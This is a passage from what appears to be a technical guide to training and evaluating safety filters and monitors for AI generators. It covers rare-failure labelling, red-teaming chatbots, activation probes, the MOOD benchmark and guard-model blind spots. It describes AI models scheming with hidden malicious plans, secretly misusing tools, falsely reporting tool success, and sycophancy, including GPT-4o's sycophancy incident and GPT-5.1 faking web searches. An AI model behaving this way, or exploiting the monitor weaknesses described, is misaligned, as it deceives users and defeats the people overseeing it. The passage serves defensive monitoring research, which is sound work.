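The classifier has a feature extractor, f_z, that turns a text x into a list of numbers, and a classification head, f_c, that predicts the categories from those numbers. During training, the team added a critic, f_d, which turns the same numbers into one score and tries to score outside texts differently from production texts. The critic's success is the gap between its average scores:

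L_d = | average of f_d(f_z(x)) over outside texts − average of f_d(f_z(x)) over production texts |

The full training objective is

min over θ_z, θ_c of [ L_c + λ × max over θ_d of L_d ]

Here θ_z, θ_c and θ_d are the parameters of the three parts, and L_c is the ordinary classification loss on labelled texts. The inner maximum trains the critic to make the gap as wide as possible. The outer minimum trains the feature extractor and the classification head to classify well while keeping the gap small. λ sets the weight of the gap relative to the classification loss, and the team used 0.01.

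A critic could widen the gap just by scaling up all its scores, so the team kept each of the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01. With this limit, the gap roughly tracks the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one set of points would have to move to match the other.

The table gives AUPRC on production traffic before and after adding the critic:

| Labelled training data | Self-harm | Graphic violence | Hate with threats | All hate |
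|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.06 → 0.28 | 0.17 → 0.45 | 0.39 → 0.64 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.09 → 0.30 | 0.09 → 0.51 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.55 → 0.48 |
| Plus 60,000 production samples | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.84 → 0.82 |

Unlabelled traffic helped most when the team had no labelled traffic. Labelled traffic usually helped more, especially with self-harm, and once the team used it, the critic added little. The synthetic examples did little to improve detection of self-harm, but this isn't a fair test of synthetic data, because the team had designed them largely to stop the classifier from treating any mention of a demographic group as hateful.

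Domain adversarial training can make violations harder to detect when they are common in the outside data but rare in production. Part of the difference between the two sources is then how often violations occur, and the feature extractor can reduce this difference by making violations look more like harmless text. This may be why the scores for hate fell in the last two rows, though Markov and colleagues suspect only that the method found no representation that suited both sources.

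### Failures that the filter confidently scores as safe

Selecting outputs by score can miss failures that the current filter scores low. A failure with a score of 0.02 is neither high-scoring nor uncertain, so only random selection can find it. Suppose one output in 5,000 is a false report that a tool call succeeded, and the filter scores all of these near zero. With 700 random labels per round, people would find one about every seven rounds. The filter would keep improving on failures it already detects, and the builder might not notice the ones it misses.

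Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, built classifiers to keep advertisements off objectionable web pages, which can be as rare as one in 10,000 or even one in 10 million. They found that active learning kept repeating its mistakes when it relied on a poor early classifier. It chose mostly harmless pages to label, while important parts of the objectionable class never entered the training data. More labels don't necessarily help. In a toy example from the lecture slides *active learning*, labelling the most uncertain points leads to a 5% error rate even with unlimited labels, although 2.5% is achievable.

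Labelling at random eventually reveals confident mistakes, but *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (2019) notes that it takes many labels. Attenberg and Provost recommend having people search for examples of the rare class. In their experiments, search improved the classifier much faster than active learning did. But they simulated search by drawing at random from pages already known to be objectionable, whereas a real searcher finds only what they think to look for. In their company's system, a mixture of search and active learning worked best.

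Another remedy is to have a general language model, prompted with the full policy, screen a sample of outputs. People can then label the outputs that it flags but the filter passes. Google's active learning method, as joejoe1313 (2025) describes it in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, also starts with labels from a prompted language model. The screening model will miss some violations too, so this helps only to the extent that it misses different ones from the filter.

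### Drawing failures out of a chatbot

People can search for a generator's failures by writing prompts. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, paid crowdworkers to hold 14-turn conversations with several chatbots and try to elicit unsafe replies. Each worker marked the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels.

The researchers collected 5,784 conversations with about 79,000 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots. That makes roughly 10,000 offensive chatbot replies, about a quarter of the chatbots' total.

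They then trained classifiers of the same size with and without this data. The table gives F1 for unsafe messages on four test sets:

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Offensive dialogue | Messages written to fool a classifier | Conversations with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets | 0.848 | 0.951 | 0.859 | 0.607 |
| Plus chatbot data, without earlier turns | 0.833 | 0.935 | 0.819 | 0.783 |
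| Plus chatbot data, with earlier turns | 0.833 | 0.936 | 0.839 | 0.808 |

The new data raised F1 on chatbot conversations by 20 points and lowered it slightly on the older test sets. Most of the gain came from the examples themselves, since the classifier did nearly as well without the earlier turns. However, the test conversations came from the same collection effort as the training data, and about two-thirds of the offensive messages in the full dataset were written by people. The F1 score therefore doesn't show how well the classifier detects the chatbot's unsafe replies.

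The researchers also tested the replies users would see by giving a chatbot 180 provocative conversations to continue. Without a filter, 55.0% of its replies were acceptable. A filter trained on the older datasets raised this to 87.2%, and one that also used the chatbot data raised it to 94.4%, leaving about 10 bad replies instead of 23. Some of the improvement may come from recognising provocations, because both filters checked the user's message as well as the chatbot's reply, and the chatbot changed the subject if either was flagged. In ordinary chat, the better filter triggered a change of subject in 0.3% of replies, compared with 2.6% for the other.

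Failures that people draw out differ from spontaneous ones because people choose the topics and often make the offensive statement themselves. In one test conversation, a person wrote that old people are gross and the unfiltered chatbot agreed. Workers tended to start with profanity, which existing classifiers already caught easily. When Xu and colleagues suggested open questions on sensitive topics instead, the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages and drew out more unsafe replies. Workers also got better with practice, both within a conversation and from one to the next. The mix of failures in such a dataset therefore depends heavily on who wrote the prompts and what they were told.

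A model's failure rate under attack is also a poor guide to its failure rate in ordinary use. In friendly conversations, an automatic classifier flagged 8.1% of replies from a chatbot trained only on Reddit and 1.8% from a version trained further on politer conversations. Under attack, the two did about equally badly, with 57.2% and 55.0% of replies acceptable, respectively.

Failures that workers provoke are still useful for training, because they are in the generator's own words and can include kinds that rarely occur otherwise. But workers trying to provoke insults won't find false reports about tools. For failures that need no provocation, it is better to choose ordinary prompts that make them more likely, as Ziegler and colleagues did with story excerpts for their injury filter.

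### How few examples can help

A few dozen real examples can noticeably improve a probe already trained on synthetic data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. With synthetic data alone, the best probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.92 on six outside datasets but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate.

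The researchers then added samples from four of these datasets, to imitate a builder who collects examples after deployment. They compared probes trained on these deployment samples alone with probes trained on synthetic data first and deployment samples afterwards:

- **With few deployment samples**, the probes that had also learned from synthetic data did far better than those that had not.
- **With 32**, the combination was already clearly better than synthetic data alone.
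- **With 256**, the combination was still better than deployment samples alone, though by a smaller margin.

With enough deployment samples, the probes also outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which had beaten them when they were trained only on synthetic data. Training on the synthetic examples and then on the deployment samples worked slightly better than mixing the two, even when the mixture repeated each deployment sample five times.

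These results understate how much labelling is usually needed to find real examples. Half of the 32 samples were high-stakes. If a failure occurs in 0.04% of outputs, finding 16 failures by random sampling requires labelling about 40,000 outputs. The deployment samples also came from existing datasets that GPT-4o had labelled, not from the monitored model's own outputs, and they closely matched the test data.

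A builder may have even fewer failures than that. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on as few as one to ten positive examples. For each number of positives, they compared a balanced training set with one that included every available negative (1,750 for detecting spam emails and 340 for detecting dishonest answers). The monitored model itself produced the dishonest answers, under pressure to contradict the answers it had given to neutral questions.

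The table shows the effect of the extra negatives, averaged over the five best probes. The researchers also tested the email probes on text-message spam, which was not in the training data.

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
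| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were very scarce, probably because the probe learns from them how much ordinary text varies. Most probes weighted the training examples so that the few positives together counted as much as all the negatives. The benefit did not clearly carry over to text messages, where recall fell, which is a good reason to take the negatives from the generator's own traffic. The averages also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a builder with five positives can't reliably identify the five best probes.

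Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a small language model write new spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the real examples would. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse on average, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar, and the probes seem to have learned the style of the model that wrote them.

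Collecting many of the generator's own failures doesn't make up for missing some kinds of failure. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) got open models to lie in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to detect lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. When they trained on several kinds together, most of the gain came from the first 400 examples. Once a builder has a few hundred examples of some kinds of failure, labelling other kinds is probably more useful than labelling more of the same.

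### A plan for 10,000 labels

Suppose a builder has one million unlabelled outputs, of which 0.05%, or 500, are failures. A first filter, trained on synthetic data, catches 60% of failures at a 1% false positive rate. Labelling 10,000 outputs at random would find about five failures. The builder could instead divide the labels like this:

| What to label | Labels | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
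| Outputs that people draw out, spread across all failure kinds in the policy | 2,000 | 500 |
| Outputs above the filter's threshold, chosen at random | 3,500 | 100 |
| Outputs just below the threshold | 1,000 | 10 |
| Outputs that the filter passes but a general language model flags | 1,500 | 15 |
| Random outputs | 1,000 | 0 or 1 |
| Second labels for outputs already labelled | 1,000 | – |

The figure of 500 drawn-out failures assumes that a quarter of the outputs fail, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. Above the threshold, the pool contains 300 failures and about 10,000 false alarms, so about 3% of the outputs labelled there will be failures. The builder should collect those labels in three or four rounds and retrain the filter after each, which should raise that percentage. The figure for outputs just below the threshold is based on a guess that 1% of them are failures.

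The general language model only has to screen 200,000 outputs, which contain about 40 failures that the filter misses. If the model flags half of these failures and 1% of the acceptable outputs, about 1% of the flagged outputs are failures, so labelling 1,500 of them would find about 15. That is a small number, but training on a failure the filter misses is likely to improve it more than training on one it already catches.

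The random outputs are there to reveal kinds of failure that nobody listed. If such a failure occurs in one output in 200, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some examples. If it occurs in one in 2,000, the chance of finding at least one example is 39%.

The 600 or so apparent failures should get a second label first, followed by high-scoring outputs that someone labelled acceptable. When Hopkins and colleagues had a language model recheck their labels with more information, about a quarter of the labels changed. The training set has so few failures that errors at that rate would seriously harm the filter.

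Before training, the builder should set aside a fifth of each group for testing and record how each output was chosen. The builder can also train on 20,000 unlabelled outputs that the filter passes, treating them all as acceptable. About four will be failures, which the general language model can help remove. The builder should train the filter on the synthetic data first and then on the labelled outputs, the order that worked best for McKenzie and colleagues. After each round, the builder can check recall on each kind of failure and shift labelling from kinds that have stopped improving to those with the lowest recall.

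How much effort to put into provoking failures depends on how easily the generator fails. At ten seconds a label, finding a failure by labelling outputs above the threshold takes about 340 seconds. If a quarter of the prompts written to provoke a failure succeed, each failure takes four prompts and four labels, so provoking failures is faster as long as a prompt takes less than about 75 seconds to write. Many current models are much harder to provoke than a chatbot from 2020. If only one prompt in 20 succeeds, each would have to take less than about seven seconds to write. In that case, the builder should provoke only the kinds of failure that rarely appear above the threshold, and use the remaining labels on ordinary outputs.

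## Failures of a kind the training data lacks

A generator may produce a kind of failure that is missing from the filter's training data, however carefully the builder collected examples. Testing how a filter handles such a failure requires knowing exactly what the filter was trained on, and developers of commercial guard models rarely publish that. A failure that is new to this year's guard model may also be in the training data for next year's. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own guard models on data that excluded seven known kinds of failure. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

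### How the benchmark works

The guard models learned from the roughly 85,000 conversations described earlier. Feng and colleagues set each guard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 new safe conversations from the same source, or about 22. They then measured recall on 784 failures of kinds found in the training data and on the seven kinds missing from it, with 583 to 2,203 conversations for each missing kind.

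The table shows the results for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with nine billion parameters:

| Failure kind | What the assistant does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | gives harmful answers like those in the training data | 90.8% |
| Controlling replies | steers the user towards self-damaging actions | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% |
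| Jailbreaks | answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3% |
| Scheming | writes out a hidden malicious plan, then a friendly reply | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | secretly uses a tool for something the user didn't ask for | 2.8% |
| False claims about tools | reports success after an error, or pretends a tool exists | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | writes code with a security hole | 0.0% |

The published average recall is 38.8%, but that includes the familiar failures. The average for the seven unfamiliar kinds alone is 31.3%. Neither average helps much in predicting recall on another unfamiliar kind, which could apparently be anywhere from 0% to over 80%.

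To check that the seven kinds of failure were missing from the guard model's training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for them in a sample. It matched 7.8% of the conversations to the description of controlling replies, and at most 2.9% to any of the other six. They attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the judging model. But controlling replies do resemble ordinary bad advice, which probably explains the high recall. In one example, the assistant tells someone who has lost a receipt to lie to the shop and make a scene.

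### Why the guard model misses them

In one test conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist. The assistant calls the right tool, which returns "An unexpected error occurred", and then tells the user that the playlist is ready. The guard model receives the whole conversation, including the error message, so it has all the context it needs. But in its training data, every tool call succeeded and had the label "safe". The rule "conversations with tool calls are safe" fits that data perfectly, so a model could learn that rule without learning to compare the reply with the tool's result.

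The guard model flagged 0.6% of these false claims and 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so it rated the false claims as slightly safer than normal text. Lowering the threshold a little would not help much, because the scores for these claims aren't close to it.

The guard model did even worse on insecure code, flagging none of the 1,998 examples. In the published example, the assistant copies part of a web address straight into a database command, which could let a visitor delete every record by editing the address. The underlying language model's pretraining data probably included many warnings about this mistake. But Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly from later training, so general knowledge about security holes doesn't lead them to flag insecure code.

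They also trained five guard models and used the highest of the five scores, hoping that the models would score unfamiliar text differently. The published average fell slightly, to 37.1%, because the models were all trained on the same data and gave very similar scores.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

Feng and colleagues combined the guard model with unfamiliarity detectors to catch more of these failures. Two measures of unfamiliarity, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, gave the best results.

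Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. They fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations and then applied it to new ones. For a text of n tokens, the standard definition is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually appeared. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. More surprising text has a higher perplexity.

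Perplexity averages log probability over all tokens, so short anomalies are hard to detect in long texts. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, and the model gives ten of them a probability of 0.001 and the rest a probability of one half. Those ten tokens raise the perplexity only from 2.0 to 2.13, a difference easily mistaken for normal variation between conversations. In a 50-token reply, the same ten would raise it to 6.9.

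Sycophantic replies tend to be full of surprising words, so perplexity works fairly well for them. A false claim about a tool may differ from an honest report by only a few common words. Kramár and colleagues avoided similar dilution in their probes by using the highest-scoring short window. This might also help with perplexity, but Feng and colleagues did not test it.

Mahalanobis distance compares the activations inside a model with those for the safe training conversations:

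distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

In the formula, h is the list of activations for the new conversation, μ is the average list for the safe conversations, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the safe conversations' activations, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The formula measures each difference from the average relative to normal variation. If two activations vary independently, one typically by 10 and the other by 1, a difference of 5 counts as 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second.

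Mahalanobis distance can separate safe from toxic text much better than ordinary distance. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones and reported an AUROC of 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance, against 0.733 with ordinary distance. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a variant that measures the distance to the average safe example and to the average unsafe example and uses the smaller of the two, so a text counts as unfamiliar only if it is far from both.

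The results also depend on which activations are used. Feng and colleagues did best with the guard model's own activations at the last token of the conversation, which gave a published average of 44.8%. Activations from the same language model before its safety training gave 39.4%, hardly better than using no detector. Feng and colleagues suggest that training the guard model to classify from the last token concentrates safety information there.

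They combined the scores with a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score

The weight λ is needed partly because Mahalanobis distances are typically between 50 and 100, while guard scores are much smaller. The researchers used the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar failures at a 1% false positive rate. They never adjusted it on the unfamiliar failures, because doing so would have defeated the purpose of the test. To use both detectors, they put the two unfamiliarity scores on a common scale and averaged them.

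### What the detectors added

These are the results for the same nine-billion-parameter model, still at a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations:

| Failure kind | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
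| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| **Average of these seven** | **31.3%** | **36.3%** | **38.1%** | **39.2%** |
| Published average, including familiar failures | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The detectors helped most with failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. The gain was 24 points on jailbreaks but less than one point on insecure code. Perplexity reduced recall on both kinds of tool failure, perhaps because tool calls follow a fixed format that a language model can easily predict.

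Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model in two dimensions to see why Mahalanobis distance helped with some kinds of failure more than others. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line, so they looked fairly familiar. Tool failures and insecure code lay far from it and had the largest relative gains, but from a starting point near zero. Even this larger model caught only 3.2% of the insecure code with Mahalanobis distance added.

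The improvement also looks modest compared with simply allowing the guard model more false positives. At a 2% false positive rate, the guard model alone has a published average of 44.1%, close to the 45.7% it reaches with both detectors at 1%. At 0.5%, adding both detectors raises the average from 33.7% to 35.5%. That small gain is discouraging for a product that can tolerate only 0.05%, but the comparison is rough because a 0.5% rate on this test set is only 11 wrongly flagged conversations.

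### False alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text

A 1% false positive rate on familiar text doesn't show how often a filter will flag harmless text of a new kind. To measure that rate, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector reduced the share flagged to 7.6%, without changing average recall on failures. That is a large improvement for little work, but 7.6% is still high, and someone first has to notice that Swahili is a problem. If 2% of a product's traffic were in a language missing from the detector's data, flagging 98.4% of it would raise the overall false positive rate from 1% to about 3%. New file formats, specialist jargon or a popular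 new type of request could cause the same problem.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, found a similar weakness in detectors that learn only from safe text. Their own method groups safe conversations into clusters and measures how far a new conversation is from the nearest cluster. When they added harmless text from two unfamiliar sources to the test, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across six language models. It was below 0.5 for three of them, meaning that harmless text tended to look more suspicious than actual failures.

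A small number of labels largely fixed this. Chen and colleagues used 1% of the failures and 1% of the new harmless text to adjust the scores within each cluster, and AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. The adjustment works because failures and unfamiliar harmless text tend to fall into different clusters. But the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test, so the result doesn't show that the adjusted detector can recognise a new kind of failure.

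The same study shows why an unfamiliarity detector should supplement a trained filter rather than replace it. At a 5% false positive rate on familiar safe text, Mahalanobis distance caught 26 to 64% of failures, depending on the language model. A probe trained on labelled failures caught 88 to 96%.

Ganguly and colleagues argue for the opposite approach. They trained a detector on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, and reported an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic text in each of 14 languages. But the harmful examples in each test came from a separate benchmark, while the safe examples came from the same collection as the training data. A detector could do well on the Hindi test by flagging all Hindi text. The Swahili result suggests this is a real risk. A fair test would need harmless text in every language.

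The detector also did much worse on some requests for harmful content. Two versions had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.73 on BeaverTails, a collection of such requests. A harmful request worded like an ordinary one may have little unusual about it.

Feng and colleagues found one compromise with a smaller downside. They prompted an instruction-tuned model for its certainty that a conversation followed a written policy, and added its uncertainty to the guard score. Average recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds rose slightly, from 31.3% to 34.0%, but the combination flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. It raised the published average for five of the six language models they tried, though never by more than about three points.

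Given these false alarms, builders should usually not block an answer just for being unfamiliar. The detector is more useful for choosing which outputs people should read. With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged hidden tool calls 8.5 times as often as familiar safe conversations, so a reviewer would find them much faster among the flagged outputs than in a random sample. For insecure code, the ratio was only 1.8. A team could read the 200 most unfamiliar outputs each week, add the harmless ones to the detector's data, and label any failures for the filter's next training run.

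### Do larger models solve the problem?

A larger guard model might generalise better because it starts with more knowledge. Feng and colleagues tested three sizes from each of two model families. The averages below cover only the seven unfamiliar kinds:

| Language model | Parameters | Guard model | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 31.3% | 39.2% |
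| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 32.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 28.5% | 37.0% |

Larger guard models did better on average, but none of the six caught any insecure code, and none caught even 1% of the false claims about tools. Larger size improved recall on the kinds of failure that the small models could already partly detect.

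Feng and colleagues emphasise that adding detectors to a small guard model works better than making the model 20 times larger. This holds for Qwen2.5, where the smallest model with both detectors slightly beats the largest without them, but not for Gemma 2, where the smallest model with detectors does worse than the nine-billion-parameter model alone. The detectors also added almost nothing to the largest Gemma model. The researchers suspect they trained that model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size.

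*AgentHazard* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that model size is the main obstacle. Its tests used harmful computer tasks split into steps that each look innocent. The 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of the guard model Qwen3Guard each flagged between 15 and 17% of the complete tasks.

### Does more varied training data solve it?

A builder can also train the filter on more kinds of failure, hoping that it learns a broader idea of what is unsafe. This is harder to test because some of the MOOD test sets resemble each other. Two of them involve tools, for example, so training on one could improve recall on the other without the filter learning anything general.

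Feng and colleagues therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data. For the "union" result, they trained seven guard models, each on the original data plus one of the seven missing kinds. They counted a failure as caught if any of the six models not trained on its kind flagged it. For the "all-but-one" result, they tested each kind on a single guard model trained on the original data plus the other six kinds. Both approaches benefit when two kinds are alike, but only the second lets one model learn from all six kinds at once.

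| Failure kind | Original data | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| **Average** | **31.3%** | **47.0%** | **51.8%** |

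For this nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, training on all the data together clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls. Elsewhere it made little difference or did slightly worse than the union. Feng and colleagues conclude that builders shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the results support varied data more strongly than it suggests. Each of the six models in a union is allowed to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one model is limited to 1%. More importantly, for all six language models, the all-but-one models had average recall 3 to 17 points higher than the guard models with both detectors. A builder who can get examples of more kinds of failure should probably do that before adding an unfamiliarity detector.

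These gains may be partly misleading, though, because the added test sets contain only failures. A guard model trained on 1,458 false claims about tools could learn to treat tool calls in general as suspicious. It would then catch more hidden tool calls without having learned to tell them from honest ones. Feng and colleagues don't report how often these models flag honest tool use. Anyone who adds a new kind of failure should also add harmless examples of the same situation.

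Other studies also suggest that transfer depends on how closely the new failures resemble the old ones. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier of user requests that was tested on four topics held out of training. On three of them, it worked about as well as it did after training on them. On the fourth, copyright violations, accuracy fell to 62.2%. A harmful request on a new topic is evidently easier to handle than an entirely new form of misbehaviour. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 153,581 examples covering misbehaviour that was relatively easy to construct. The improvement was largely confined to similar misbehaviour.

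The most encouraging evidence comes from Martin and Roger (2026), *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* They fine-tuned language models to recognise users who wanted help with cyberattacks, then tested whether the models could recognise AI agents that had taken dangerous actions nobody requested. This gave 75% of the improvement from training directly on agent transcripts. Less closely related training data helped less. When they had only a few agent transcripts, adding up to 14 times as much cyberattack data still improved the results.

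Their models had an advantage over the guard models in MOOD because they were prompted with a description of what to look for. A builder can write such a prompt without examples of the failure, but only if they can already describe it, so this approach can't be used for failures that nobody has thought of.

The fine-tuned models also sometimes ignored the prompt. A model trained on cyberattacks flagged chemical weapons and misinformation even when the question was only about cyberattacks. When Martin and Roger showed a model similar conversations but asked whether the user was French, it still tended to answer yes if the conversation was harmful. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both problems but slightly reduced performance on the original task. A builder who hopes to handle new kinds of failure by editing the prompt should check that the filter still responds to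 the edit.

### How well the results apply to real filters

MOOD's failures are artificial, and some are probably easier to spot than real ones would be. In the published scheming example, the assistant writes in its notes that its goal is to give friendly advice that "subtly encourages self-harm". A real model might never state its aim so openly. Yet the guard model caught only 37.1% of the scheming conversations.

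Other test cases may not be failures. In the published jailbreak example, the user asks in code how to sabotage an aeroplane's navigation system, and the assistant replies with a harmless summary of how such systems work. The benchmark counts this as unsafe. If many jailbreak conversations are like this one, some of the guard model's apparent misses were correct decisions.

The training set is also much narrower than a commercial one. A company that sells guard models will have trained them on many jailbreaks, so the 46.3% is weak evidence of how those products handle jailbreaks. The benchmark does show how badly a filter can do on material its training data lacks. Broad training does not guarantee good results on new material either. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), one widely used guard model scored 91.0%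 on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on 145 new ones, while another's score fell by only 6.5 points.

### Unexpected failures in deployed chatbots

Developers have seen such failures in their own products. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

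The update had passed OpenAI's tests. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

The company's account concerns tests before release, not output filters, but a filter for forbidden content would have had the same gap, because a reply can praise a reckless decision without containing a threat, a slur or dangerous instructions. The filter's builders would have had to recognize sycophancy as a failure before collecting examples of it.

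A later case closely resembles the tool failures in MOOD. The forum user Jayjader quotes a passage, apparently by OpenAI, about a training bug that rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. According to the passage, tests built from real GPT-5 traffic had revealed the problem before release, so conversations with an older model can expose failures that nobody thought to write tests for.

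Longer tasks create more opportunities for such surprises. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

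## Setting the threshold and measuring misses when failures are rare

A builder can set a filter's threshold without seeing any failures, because the threshold determines how many acceptable outputs the filter wrongly flags. Any generator in use produces plenty of acceptable outputs to test this on. Measuring how many failures get through is much harder, because most of them are among millions of outputs that nobody has read.

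### Setting the threshold on ordinary outputs

To set the threshold, the builder runs the filter on a large random sample of the generator's outputs and sorts them by score. With 100,000 acceptable outputs and a target false positive rate of 0.05%, the threshold goes just below the 50th-highest score. The true rate is then probably between 0.037% and 0.066%. With only 2,000 outputs, the threshold would depend on the single highest score, and the true rate could be as high as 0.18%.

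Someone should read the few hundred highest-scoring outputs before setting the threshold. If 0.05% of the sample are failures and the filter works well, most of the top 50 will be failures. Counting them as acceptable would put the threshold too high, so the filter would miss failures it could have caught.

Acceptable text from another source is a poor substitute for a product's own traffic when setting the threshold. In the hate-speech tests described earlier, Perspective wrongly flagged harmless texts from GPT-4 almost three times as often as those from GPT-3.5. Feng and colleagues set their thresholds on safe conversations from the training source, which suits a benchmark but not a product, whose false alarms come from its own traffic.

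Recall can't be measured this way, because it depends on which failures the generator produces and how it words them. An external test can show that a filter is bad at catching some kind of failure, but the filter's overall score on that test can be far from its recall in use, as in the earlier example of threats and false tool reports.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research's 2022 project is one of the few that measured a filter's misses on a large random sample of its generator's outputs. The generator's task was to continue a story by one sentence without injuring anyone. Ziegler and colleagues defined an injury as new harm to a living person or animal, at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted.

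The first training set came from the generator itself, a 2.7-billion-parameter model the team had fine-tuned on fan fiction. The team wrote simple rules to find prompts likely to lead to an injury, such as looking for the word "sliced" near a weapon like "sword" but not near a food like "bread". They applied the rules to the next sentence of each original story, replaced that sentence with one from the generator, and had people label the result.

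The team chose the threshold by measuring its effect on quality. Raters compared pairs of unfiltered continuations and picked the better one. From these ratings, the team could estimate how good the stories would be at any threshold. They chose the lowest threshold at which they were confident that filtered sentences would win at least 48% of comparisons with unfiltered ones, where 50% means no loss in quality.

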